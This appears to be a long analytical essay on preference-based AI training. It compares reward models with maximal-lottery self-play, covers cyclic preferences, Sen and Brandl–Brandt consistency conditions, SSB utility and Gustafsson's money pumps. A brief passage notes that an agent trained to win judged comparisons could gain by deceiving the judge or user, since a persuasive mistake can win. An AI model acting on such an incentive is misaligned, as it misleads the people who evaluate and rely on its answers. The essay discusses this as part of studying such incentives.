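Munos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Fitted rewards match each response's average win rate, but they can be wrong about particular pairs. Suppose they give the wrong probability that y beats y′. If the developer samples y′ more often and all other responses proportionally less, that error gets more weight. The old rewards then no longer match y's average win rate, so refitting must change them. Therefore, whenever the formula can't represent the judge's preferences exactly, some change in the sample changes the fitted rewards,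 even if every response remains in the sample.

The ranking can flip even when the preferences aren't cyclic. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with five simulated voters who choose a favorite color. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, but red wins 70% of its comparisons on average and blue 60%, because everyone prefers red to green. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on 2,048 generated comparisons. The reward-trained policy almost always answered red when all three colors were available, and almost always answered blue when only red and blue were. A policy trained with a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery answered blue in both cases.

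In that experiment, the game is the more stable method. The reward-trained policy reversed its choice between red and blue when green became available, although no voter's preference between those two had changed. The maximal lottery can't do this when there is a Condorcet winner, since an option that beats every other option on a menu also beats the others on any smaller menu that includes it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that researchers use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different properties, which helps explain why some papers say that RLHF has it and others say that it doesn't. Luce's version requires the odds between two options to stay the same when the other options on the menu change. A policy trained on one fixed reward satisfies this if the developer just removes options and rescales the remaining probabilities. Kenneth Arrow's version, from voting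 theory, requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. The color experiment showed that refitted rewards violate Arrow's version. The judge's comparison of A with C satisfies it trivially, because it is a single number that B doesn't affect.

### Consistent choice without transitivity

Economists usually assess choices from different menus with two conditions:

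- **Contraction:** an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- **Expansion:** an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined.

If the options are single responses, an agent whose pairwise choices form a cycle can't satisfy contraction. Whichever response it picks from {A, B, C}, it rejects that response in one of the pairs, because C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that, when every finite menu can arise, an agent satisfies the two conditions together exactly when it chooses the options that nothing else on the menu beats, according to some preference relation. With finitely many options, that relation can't contain cycles, because a menu containing only the options in a cycle would have no unbeaten option.

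A policy can also choose any lottery over the responses, so the options on each menu become lotteries. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) restates both conditions for convex menus, where every mixture of two available lotteries is also available. Combining two menus then also adds every mixture of a lottery from one with a lottery from the other.

Maximal lotteries meet both conditions, even when preferences are intransitive. A lottery is chosen from a menu if it wins at least half the time against every lottery on that menu. Removing rivals can't make it lose, so contraction holds. Its win probability against a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of its win probabilities against each one. So if it wins at least half the time against every lottery on two menus, it also does so against any mixture of those lotteries, and expansion holds.

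In the running example, the lottery chosen from the full menu gives some probability to B, so it is not available on the menu {A, C}, and contraction doesn't constrain the policy's choice from that menu. The apparent violation comes from counting A as "chosen" from the full menu because it has positive probability, when the policy chose the whole lottery.

The conditions do apply when the lottery remains available. Response D beats A head to head but wins only 43.3% of the time against the lottery. The lottery is the choice from {A, B, C, D}, so by contraction it is also the choice from {A, B, C}. If it is also the choice when another response E replaces D, then by expansion it is the choice when all five are available. Brandl and colleagues call the two conditions together agenda-consistency. They mention that Pattanaik and Peleg reached an impossibility result for random choice in 1986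 using a stronger version of contraction, so the result depends partly on how one extends contraction from single options to lotteries.

Brandl and Brandt's theorem covers more than maximal lotteries. It applies to preference relations that are continuous, so that small changes in the lotteries don't overturn a strict preference, and convex, so that mixing lotteries preserves preferences (for example, if p and q are both preferred to r, so is any mixture of p and q). Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that such a relation always has an unbeaten option on a closed convex menu, even if the relation contains cycles. Brandl and Brandt show that, under mild technical assumptions, a rule for choosing from convex menus satisfies contraction and expansion if and only if it picks the unbeaten options of some continuous and convex relation. Sen's equivalence therefore still holds in this setting without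 ruling out cycles.

Contraction and one stronger form of expansion together imply that a transitive relation explains the choices. This form requires that if two options are both chosen from a small menu, then either both or neither must be chosen from any larger menu that includes the small one. The running example violates this requirement. On the menu containing the maximal lottery, "always A" and all mixtures of the two, every option ties and is chosen, because A wins exactly half the time against the lottery. On the full menu, the lottery is still chosen but "always A" is not, because it loses to C.

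So the dispute is about whether coherence requires this stronger form. One reason to require it is that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it seems odd for only one to be acceptable. But when preferences are cyclic, two options that tie with each other may not do equally well against everything else. Contraction and expansion alone can't settle the dispute, so an argument for a scalar goal that appeals only to them fails.

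The argument also relies on treating the lottery as the thing chosen. This is natural in Brandl and Brandt's example, where 100 delegates must divide a tax budget and majorities form a cycle over three of the four proposals. Their rule gives two of these proposals a weight of 1/6 each and the third 2/3, which produces a single budget that the country can adopt. But a language model's user receives one response rather than the lottery, and that response may well lose to another on the menu. Brandl and Brandt also apply the point about convex menus to the money-pump argument, the usual case against cyclic preferences.

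The policy must also be able to randomize in practice. If a developer sets the model to always return its most likely response, then with no penalty it would answer C from the full menu and B from {B, C}. This violates contraction even on the lottery reading, because "always C" is available on both menus.

### Pairwise utility

An ordinary utility function assigns a number to each lottery. The judge's preferences fit a more general representation, which assigns a number to each pair of lotteries. The economist Peter Fishburn introduced it in 1982 as skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, or pairwise utility. The function φ(p, q) is positive when p is preferred to q, negative when q is preferred to p, and zero when they tie. Skew-symmetric means φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). Bilinear means that mixing lotteries in either argument averages the values of φ in the same proportions.

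As Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) note in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, these two properties imply that the values for pairs of single outcomes determine everything else:

φ(p, q) = sum over x and y of p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y).

For the judge in the running example, we can set φ to the margins, so φ(A, B) = 0.6, φ(B, C) = 0.4 and φ(C, A) = 0.2. For any two lotteries, φ(p, q) is then 2P(p ≻ q) − 1, which is positive exactly when p wins more than half the time. Although φ includes the cycle, the agent still has a best lottery, which is the maximal lottery p for which φ(p, q) is not negative for any q.

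Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences have this form if and only if they are continuous, convex and symmetric. Symmetry is a technical condition on indifference. Fishburn explained it as meaning that the degree to which p is preferred to q is equal and opposite to the degree to which q is preferred to p, and he was unsure whether to treat this as a convention or a testable hypothesis. Adding the two conditions that the judge violates leads to ordinary expected utility in two steps.

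| Conditions | Representation | p is preferred to q when |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity, convexity and symmetry | Pairwise (SSB) utility | φ(p, q) > 0 |
| The same, plus transitivity | Weighted linear utility | u(p)/w(p) > u(q)/w(q) |
| The same, plus independence | Expected utility | u(p) > u(q) |

In the table, u(p) is the expected utility of lottery p, and w(p) is its expected weight, where each outcome's weight is a second, positive number. The ratio u(p)/w(p) gives each lottery one number, so cycles are impossible. The ratio still isn't a scalar goal, because its value for a mixture is generally not the probability-weighted average of its values for the parts.

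Suppose three new responses have these values: X has a ratio of 1 and a weight of 1, Y has a ratio of 0.9 and a weight of 3, and Z has a ratio of 0 and a weight of 1. The agent prefers X to Y. An even mixture with Z has a ratio of 0.5 for X and 2.7/4 = 0.675 for Y. Mixing each response with Z therefore reverses the preference, which violates independence. Requiring independence makes the weights equal, and the pairwise function then becomes a difference, φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) call such a function separable in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*.

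If φ is separable, φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) must equal φ(A, C). For the judge, the sum is 1.0, but φ(A, C) is −0.2. The judge already fails at the transitivity step, because its preferences over single responses form a cycle.

The transitivity condition applies to lotteries, and an agent can fail it even if it ranks single responses consistently. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the larger one. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 5 times in 9. Each policy averages 5, so an agent that maximized the expected number would be indifferent among them.

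A Bradley–Terry judge whose rewards are far enough apart behaves almost exactly like this judge and has the same cycle. If every number is available, the game's solution is still to always answer 9. But if a developer could choose only one of these three policies or a mixture of them, winning more often and getting a higher average would be different objectives, even though a single score ranks the responses.

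Becker and colleagues point out that under expected utility, an agent strictly prefers a best option on a menu to every option that isn't a best one. Pairwise utility doesn't guarantee this. In the running example, "always A" is not a best option, yet it ties with the maximal lottery. The difference matters in their setting, where several agents share out objects by lottery. They construct a case with three agents and three objects in which one agent's preferences aren't transitive and no assignment is both efficient and free of envy. They also show that a mild extra condition on preferences restores the guarantee.

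### Menus arrive as prompts

Everything so far assumes a new equilibrium for each menu. A deployed model has one set of parameters and gets its menu from the prompt. "Choose between A and C" and "choose between A, B and C" are different prompts, and NLHF defines a separate equilibrium for each.

If the training data include all the menus, one model can learn to answer A, B and C on the three pairs and mix on the full menu. However, a reward model's scores also depend on the prompt, so it can score C above A when the prompt offers only those two and below A when the prompt also offers B. An RLHF policy trained on the same prompts would therefore show the same cycle on the pairs and would differ from the game's policy only on the full menu, where it would always answer A.

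We could call these prompt-dependent rewards a scalar goal if we counted "C when the alternative was A" and "C when the alternative was B" as different outcomes. But if every set of available responses creates new outcomes, a score can fit any pattern of choices, and we can't use an agent's choices from one set to predict its choices from another.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when a language model makes a one-token choice on a single prompt, its logits can always serve as utilities. The model samples each token with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature). This is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and choosing the highest total, which is a standard model of noisy utility maximization. Whether the logits amount to a stable preference depends on how they change between prompts.

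Theory doesn't determine how a model will answer when offered a menu that never appeared in training. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the full menu, without a penalty, and a user then offers just B and C. If the model has learned fixed strengths, it keeps the lottery's 1:3 ratio of B to C and answers C 75% of the time. If it has learned something like the judge's comparisons, it answers B. A model could also do neither. B against C is a better test than A against C, because both accounts predict that the model will favor C over A.

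The color experiments don't show whether one scalar goal still fits when the available responses change, because no trained policy faced a menu other than its own. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained each policy on one fixed prompt and wrote a separate prompt for the two-color menu. They also trained policies on three voters whose rankings form a cycle. The self-play policy gave each color about a third of the time, while the reward-trained policy always gave the same one. This confirms that training can reach the mixture in a very small case, but the experiments didn't include a two-color menu for these voters.

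Studies of other models suggest that menu effects are common even where nobody has trained for cycles. Rajput and colleagues made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They had it sort texts into categories and measured the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival. Adding one option typically changed these odds by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for random variation between runs. Even an unrelated option that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed them. They also ran two small models locally. One scores each option separately, and its odds barely moved. The other reads the whole list in its prompt, and one added option typically changed its odds by a factor of 2 to 3.

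In the running example at τ = 0.1, moving from the full menu to a pair changes the odds by factors of about 3, 9 and 14 relative to the frozen prediction. An ordinary model's odds can change by a factor close to the smallest of these just because the list in its prompt is different. A change in the odds is therefore weak evidence that training has instilled a cycle.

Which option a model prefers seems to be more stable than how strongly it prefers it. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so. Adding an investment that was plainly worse than another, or changing the order of the options, could still change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects changed the model's choice mainly when it was close to indifferent. Buchanan and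 Foster also fine-tuned an open model toward utility functions with preset attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets.

These results are some evidence that models can keep a scalar preference across many sets of options, and that a complete preference cycle would be noticeable. They are weak evidence about models trained on cyclic preferences, because options that differ in return and risk are easy to rank consistently, and the fine-tuning target was a scalar. A direct test would train one model on the full set of options with a cyclic judge, then offer it each pair in both orders and compare its choices with the ones it made before training.

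## Is winning the comparison itself a coherent goal?

Winning is a coherent goal against any given rival. If an outcome includes both the agent's response and the rival's, an agent that cares only about winning is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and its cyclic choices among responses follow from that one goal. However, the agent's ranking of responses depends on which rival it expects, and the goal doesn't determine that. We also can't predict much from the goal unless we specify the judge in advance. If we can choose the judge or the outcomes after seeing the behavior, we can describe almost any behavior as coherent.

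### Counting wins as outcomes

We can define an outcome as the agent's response y, the rival's response z, and the judge's verdict. If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, then the expected utility of a pair (y, z) before the verdict is P(y ≻ z), and the expected utility of a policy π against a rival ρ is P(π ≻ ρ).

This utility function never changes, and it removes the earlier conflict with independence. There, a lottery over A and C won only 46.25% of the time against the same lottery with B in place of A, because each side drew separately. The two sides had a response in common but not an outcome. If a single draw settled both sides, the agent would face the pair (A, B) a quarter of the time and (C, C) otherwise, and would win

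0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%.

That is better than even, as independence requires when the outcomes are pairs.

The ranking of the responses still depends on the rival:

| Rival | Ranking of responses | Win probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C, A, B | 60%, 50%, 20% |
| Always B | A, B, C | 80%, 50%, 30% |
| Always C | B, C, A | 70%, 50%, 40% |

Each ranking is transitive, but together their majorities form a cycle, as those of Brandt's five voters do. Two of the three rivals make A better than B, two make B better than C, and two make C better than A. An agent that wants to win therefore has a fixed goal over verdicts but not over responses.

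### One user with one utility function

The forum post *Maximal lotteries for value learning* applies the same idea to a robot that serves one person. Ann asks the robot, Bob, to buy her favorite fruit. Bob knows that she likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, each with probability 1/3. He can buy ten of one kind or a basket with one of each. Bob imagines competing with another robot, and whichever gives Ann more utility wins.

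The basket beats ten of any one fruit two times in three, because Ann probably dislikes that fruit. The basket therefore wins, even though it gives her only one piece of fruit she likes, while ten of one kind would give her an average of 3.3 pieces she likes. The solution to this game is a maximal lottery, as in NLHF without a penalty, except that Ann's possible utility functions take the place of voters.

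Bob wouldn't maximize Ann's utility even if he knew her utility function completely. Suppose her utility equals her wealth, and Bob can get her either $10 for sure or a 10% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $100 on average, but the sure $10 does better 90% of the time, so Bob chooses the $10.

The post gives a general rule for such choices. Let one option pay a larger sum with probability x, and let the other pay a smaller sum with probability y, independently. The first option does better whenever it pays, which has probability x. The second does better only when it pays and the first doesn't, which has probability y(1 − x). If neither pays, they tie. The larger sum is therefore the better choice when

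x > y(1 − x), which rearranges to x > y/(1 + y).

The rule doesn't depend on the sums, except that one must be larger. When the smaller sum is certain, y = 1 and the threshold is 1/2. Bob would therefore take a 60% chance of $101 over a sure $100, giving up about $39 on average for the chance of one extra dollar. The post points out that risk aversion can't explain this choice.

Bob's choices also violate independence with respect to Ann's utility. If both chances are halved, the options become a 30% chance of $101 and a 50% chance of $100. The threshold is now 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, so Bob switches to the $100 option. Yet the only change was to mix each option 50-50 with getting nothing.

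According to the post, this isn't a defect in Bob, because Ann's utility is only a means to winning. Independence applies to an agent's final goals, and Bob's only final outcomes are winning and losing. This is a sound defense of Bob's coherence, but it doesn't help Ann, who loses $90 on average when Bob takes the sure $10.

The size of the loss depends on how many rounds are played before the results are compared. According to the post, if the same gamble is repeated many times before the comparison, the winning policy approaches the one that maximizes expected utility. When each round offers a choice between a sure $10 and a 10% chance of $1,000, always taking the $10 beats always gambling 53% of the time if totals are compared after six rounds. After seven rounds, always gambling wins 52% of the time, because it usually pays out at least once.

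Outright cycles can also arise with one user and one utility function. Take three dice, each with three equally likely faces that show Ann's utility. They have the same numbers as the three policies in the example from Munos and colleagues. Of the nine equally likely pairs of faces in each contest, the favored die wins five:

- **{2, 4, 9} against {1, 6, 8}:** the 2 and the 4 each beat one face, and the 9 beats all three.
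- **{1, 6, 8} against {3, 5, 7}:** the 1 beats nothing, the 6 beats two faces, and the 8 beats all three.
- **{3, 5, 7} against {2, 4, 9}:** the 3 beats one face, and the 5 and the 7 each beat two.

All three dice average 5. Changing the first die's 9 to 900 would raise its average to 302 without affecting any of these results. An agent that picks the likelier winner would still choose {3, 5, 7} over the first die.

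The 200% limit on cycles among consistent raters applies here too, because at most two of the three favored dice can win their contests in any one roll. The dice's three win rates add up to about 167%, which is within the limit, but the judge's three preference rates in the running example add up to 210%. The judge therefore can't represent one user with a fixed utility function who is comparing uncertain outcomes.

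### The fund manager's contest

Economists have studied the same pattern in human choice. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, compare a person weighing the attributes of risky options to a group of voters. They argue that the relation "likely to turn out greater than" can run in a cycle, and that cyclic choices can be justified. The main example in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) is a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio does best over the following year. The brokers choose from three portfolios with independent returns, called F, G and H here.

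| Portfolio | Return | More likely to beat |
|---|---|---|
| F | $4m with probability 2/3, $1m with probability 1/3 | G, with probability 2/3 |
| G | $3m for certain | H, with probability 2/3 |
| H | $5m with probability 1/3, $2m with probability 2/3 | F, with probability 5/9 |

All three return $3m on average. A broker who assumed that preferences must be transitive would infer that F is better than H, because F is better than G and G is better than H. But a broker who chose F would beat H only four times in nine. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that relying on transitivity can lead to a worse choice, and add that businesses use incentives like these.

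The example shows that a sensible person can choose among portfolios in a cycle, but it gives no reason to think that the broker's final goal is cyclic, since the broker always prefers the reward to no reward. The cycle also depends on the assumption that the rival holds whichever portfolio the broker rejects. If the rival always holds G, F wins with probability 2/3, G with probability 1/2 and H with probability 1/3. The broker then has a transitive ranking and no reason to depart from it.

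The number of rivals matters too. If three brokers hold one portfolio each, F finishes first with probability 4/9, H with probability 3/9 and G with probability 2/9. F is now the best choice, although H beats it head to head. "Choose the portfolio most likely to win" therefore does not determine a choice until we know how many rivals there are and what they hold.

Butler and Pogrebna also tested whether people's choices among lotteries form cycles when nobody rewards them for beating a rival. They offered 100 students at the University of Warwick pairwise choices from 11 sets of three lotteries, and later offered the same choices again. In one set, 59% of the students chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second time. In the other sets, the share ranged from 4% to 35%.

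But the students don't seem to have been choosing whichever lottery was more likely to pay more. In the set with the most cycles, lottery A paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, B paid a certain £10, and C paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. The most common pattern was to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. In each choice, the rejected lottery had the better chance of paying more. The experiment is evidence that people can have cyclic preferences, but not that a wish to win causes them.

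### How freely can we redescribe outcomes?

Treating the rival's response as part of the outcome is one case of a general strategy for defending coherence. The philosopher John Broome gave a well-known example, which Filipović (2024) sets out in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless we distinguish "home without cowardice", which he ranks above Rome, from "home with cowardice", which he ranks below mountaineering.

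Broome saw a problem with this strategy. If the rejected alternative can always count as part of the outcome, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences. The same problem arises with prompt-dependent rewards. Filipović gives the example of an investor who cares only about returns but, for no good reason, has cyclic preferences among three car companies' stocks. Redescribing the outcomes this way makes the investor's preferences as coherent as Maurice's.

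Shah makes a similar point about whole policies in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Suppose we know which action an agent takes after every possible history. For each history, we can assign a utility of 1 to the action the agent would take and 0 to every other action. The agent then maximizes expected utility, whatever it does. This utility function is just a record of the agent's behavior, so we can't learn anything from it that we didn't already know.

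The simplest way to avoid this is to restrict which differences count. Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A broker's win passes this test because winning brings a reward. The result is less clear for a language model's answers. A user who receives answer C gets the same text whether the rival wrote A or B, so the outcome is the same from the user's point of view. Filipović objects that the test can be circular, because to decide whether a difference matters, we need to know whether it changes the outcome's value, which is often the point in dispute.

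Another philosopher, James Dreier, suggested asking the agent. If Maurice cares about how staying home relates to the option he rejected, his preferences are rational, but if he hadn't noticed the cycle, they aren't. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that asking about one relation isn't enough. Someone else could have the same cycle because of a different pair of options, so we would need to check every pair.

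The goal of winning can meet this stricter demand, because the judge assigns a value to every pair. An agent with this goal should prefer giving C against A (a 60% chance of winning) to giving C against B (30%), and should rank all other pairs by their chance of winning too. These values come from the judge rather than from the agent's choices, so the agent's choices could contradict them. This is the main difference between the goal of winning and the utility function in Shah's construction.

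The difference disappears if we can pick the judge after seeing the policy. For any mixture that gives all three responses some probability, we can choose the judge's margins so that the mixture is the maximal lottery. For a policy that answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, one such judge prefers B to C 75% of the time, C to A 65% and A to B 60%. Without a specified judge, the claim that a policy is trying to win can explain any such mixture.

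Even with the judge fixed, behavior that fits the goal of winning doesn't establish that the agent has that goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, responds to Shah that behavior isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalize it, since coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Mamou similarly argues that decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't determine whether a given description does. Whether training gives a model the goal of winning is therefore an empirical question.

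### What the goal predicts and what it leaves open

An agent that wanted to win would care about its rival. Suppose the rival plays the maximal lottery, and the agent can read the rival's response before writing its own. It could answer C to A, A to B and B to C, and it would win

1/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 80% + 1/2 × 70% = 68.3%

of the time, instead of 50%. An agent with fixed scores for responses would gain nothing from looking, because its best response would be the same whatever the rival wrote. NLHF doesn't let one policy see the other's response before answering, so this difference wouldn't show up in ordinary training.

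An agent whose goal is to win the comparison would also care about the judge. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* compares the results that Ann actually gets, and considers comparing expected results instead. The robot would then gain by deluding itself about its plan if the expectations were its own, or by deceiving Ann if they were hers. Preference training resembles the second case, because the judge reads two texts and decides which seems better, so a persuasive mistake can win. The post also evaluates results by the utility function Ann had at the start, so that the robot gains nothing by changing what she wants.

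Some of these incentives are harmless. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* proves that a player of the game is never worse off for learning about the user's preferences if it gives up nothing to do so. Suppose the player can check whether a switch is on, and has a strategy for each case that wins at least half the time against any rival. Checking the switch and using the matching strategy then wins at least half the time overall, because the overall win probability is a weighted average of the win probabilities in the two cases. Bob would therefore always ask Ann which fruit she likes if he gave up nothing by asking.

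The goal of winning also determines which payoff to use. If all wins are equally good and all losses equally bad, expected utility depends only on the ordinary win probability. An agent that maximized the average log-odds of winning would have to care about something else, such as the strength of the judge's preference.

But the goal doesn't determine the policy, because expected utility also depends on beliefs about the rival. An agent that thinks the rival is equally likely to answer A, B or C should always answer A, which has the highest average win rate and was also the RLHF choice in the running example. An agent that prepares for the worst possible rival should play the maximal lottery instead. The two agents have the same goal and the same judge and differ only in how they handle uncertainty about the rival, so preparing for the worst is a rule added to the goal of winning.

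## Can an agent with cyclic preferences of this kind be exploited?

An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited if it can keep trading after it has drawn a response and follows its current preference at each step. Someone who knows its preferences can then sell it A, B and C in a cycle and collect a fee each round. The agent avoids this if its draw is final or if it follows a plan chosen in advance. Training that compares whole series of trades can produce such a plan. A maximal lottery over these series gives zero probability to any that returns the agent to its starting option with less money, provided that the judge counts the lost money in every comparison, but the preferences among the other options remain cyclic.

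### The basic money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, and that leaves it with what it started with but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less.

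The same thing can happen with the judge in the running example. Suppose an agent shares the judge's preferences and holds A.

1. An exploiter offers C for A. C beats A 60% of the time, so the agent accepts.
2. The exploiter offers B for C. B beats C 70% of the time, so the agent accepts.
3. The exploiter offers A for B, plus a small fee. A beats B 80% of the time, so the agent pays.

The last step assumes that the agent will pay something to get an option it prefers. Gustafsson states this as the general premise that if an agent prefers one option to another, it also prefers some slightly worse version of the first to the second. Without this premise, an agent could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything.

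Suppose that each fee attached to an option lowers its win probability by 2 percentage points in every comparison, and that equal fees on both sides cancel out. A with one fee attached, written A⁻, then beats B 78% of the time and A 48% of the time. With fees this small, the exploiter can charge for all three trades, because even the weakest preference, C over A, only drops from 60% to 58%.

The fee has to be a loss of something that matters to the agent, but it doesn't have to be money. Gustafsson points out that giving money away isn't irrational if you don't care about having it.

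### An agent that foresees the trades

These three trades work only on an agent that considers each offer in isolation. Gustafsson doesn't find this version of the argument convincing, because being exploited by someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you're irrational. In a fair test, the agent knows all the offers in advance.

An agent that knows the offers in advance can reason backward from the last one. It would trade B for A⁻ at the third offer, so accepting B at the second would leave it with A⁻. C beats A⁻ 62% of the time, so the agent keeps C and never pays.

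Gustafsson's strongest version, the Upfront Money Pump, works on this agent too. The agent again holds A, and the exploiter announces three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

1. Pay one fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer, the agent would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, and since B beats C, the agent would take B. Refusing the first offer then leads to B, and A⁻ beats B 78% of the time. So the agent pays the fee at the first offer, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

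The order of the offers avoids a common objection to backward reasoning, which is that it often relies on assuming that an agent would still choose rationally, and trust itself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series of offers, so Gustafsson needs to assume rationality and self-trust only at points the agent can reach without an irrational choice.

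The exploiter can also raise the price by adding more offers at the start. The agent prefers C⁻ to A⁻, B⁻ to C⁻, and A with two fees to B⁻. Each trip around the cycle adds a fee to what the agent would pay at the first offer. Gustafsson describes a version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it already had. This works only if the agent's preferences stay the same when every option gets worse by the same amount.

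One might defend the agent by saying that it never really had the chance to keep A for free, since it knew it would later swap A for something else. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, but blames the preferences for putting A out of reach. The argument rests on three further principles:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free.
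- What is rational at any point depends only on the options still within reach.
- If preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Under the last principle, it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump, and Gustafsson says the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. But the likelihood matters a great deal to someone deploying an AI agent, because the agent loses money only if somebody can make it the right offers and it responds as the argument describes.

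Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, rejects the money pump argument because it "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world" (quoted in Brandl and Brandt). Brandl and Brandt take the transitive part to be money. More money is always better, so the fees from separate trades can be added up on a single scale, but the agent's preferences among A, B and C have no such scale.

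The Upfront Money Pump uses only four direct comparisons: A beats A⁻, A⁻ beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It infers none of these from the others, so this complaint, though reasonable against an argument that assumes its conclusion, does not apply here. An agent can reject the conclusion by denying that it should care about the free option it gave up, but it would be disputing the principles above, not transitivity.

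### Before and after the draw

Brandl and Brandt's second reply is that the pump presents the options in pairs and leaves out the mixtures. If the agent could choose from all mixtures of A, B and C, they argue, it would choose the maximal lottery and not be tempted to exchange it later.

This reply works before the lottery is drawn. A, B, C and their mixtures tie with the maximal lottery, but with a fee attached they win only 48% of the time, so the agent refuses every paid swap. The agent is indifferent to free swaps, so it might give up the lottery for A, and the pump could then start. But its preferences don't require it to accept that swap, so an exploiter can't rely on this.

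The reply fails after the draw. Suppose the draw produces A. A redraw would only tie with A, but C beats A 60% of the time, so the agent will pay to swap A for C. It will then pay to swap C for B, and B for A. Although the lottery is the agent's best choice among lotteries, the agent prefers some other response to whichever one it draws. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that picks at random among equally good options doesn't have this problem, because it gains nothing by trading the option it draws for another.

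Offering the whole menu again doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that after each draw the agent can keep its response for free, pay one fee to switch to any other response, or randomize among these options. If it holds A, the margins are 0.64 for A over B⁻, 0.40 for B⁻ over C⁻, and 0.16 for C⁻ over A. By the earlier rule for three-way cycles, the agent's best lottery is to keep A a third of the time and pay for B or C otherwise. It pays five times in six if it holds B and half the time if it holds C. If the exploiter repeats the offer and the agent considers each round separately, the agent pays in about 61% of rounds in the long run.

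Brandl and Brandt's reply fits their tax-budget example, where no outcome is drawn at random. For an agent that has to act on a single response, the reply fits only if the agent can't trade that response afterward.

An agent with foresight still loses money, but in a different way. Gustafsson gives a money pump for preferences that violate independence, as the judge's do. For example, A beats B, but when each is mixed with the same three-quarters chance of C, the lottery with B beats the lottery with A 53.75% of the time.

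Suppose the agent holds the lottery with B. The exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for one fee. If the agent refuses and the draw produces B, the exploiter will offer A in exchange. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing to pay now amounts to holding the lottery with A. Even after the fee, the lottery with B beats the lottery with A 51.75% of the time. The agent therefore pays to prevent a trade that it would want to make if B were drawn.

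An exploiter can do the same to an agent that holds the maximal lottery. Gustafsson describes a similar case that starts with an even lottery over A, B and C and is aimed at agents who try to protect themselves by avoiding any step that might lead to a result they would never choose directly. The case works as follows when adapted to the running example.

1. The exploiter offers to leave the agent with its lottery for one fee.
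2. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers C for A, A for B, or B for C, at a price of two fees.

The agent would accept any of these later swaps because the new response wins 56%, 76% or 66% of the time, even with two fees. Refusing the first offer would therefore give it C a third of the time, A a sixth and B half, always with two fees. That mixture would tie with the maximal lottery if there were no fees, but the maximal lottery with one fee beats the mixture with two fees 52% of the time, so the agent accepts the first offer and pays immediately.

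If the agent compares the two lotteries using separate draws, as the judge does, they tie. If it already holds a response and compares it with its replacement, the two sides share a draw, and the replacement wins 68.3% of the time before fees. The agent can therefore be indifferent to a trade before it has a response and favor the trade once it does.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent could avoid all these losses by deciding to draw once and keep the result. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even when it would now prefer to depart from it. In the Upfront Money Pump, it could plan to refuse all three offers and then do so.

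*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions of this approach and rejects them all. The table shows how each applies to an agent that planned to keep A and can now take C.

| Version | How the agent keeps A | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It acts against its preference for C. | Acting against your overall preference is irrational. |
| Revision | It changes its preferences and now prefers A. | If it must change them to be safe, the original preferences were irrational. |
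| Constraint | Adopting the plan makes it unable to take C. | People can still depart from their plans. |
| Second-order | A wish to be steadfast outweighs its preference for C. | That wish should already count in its overall preferences. |
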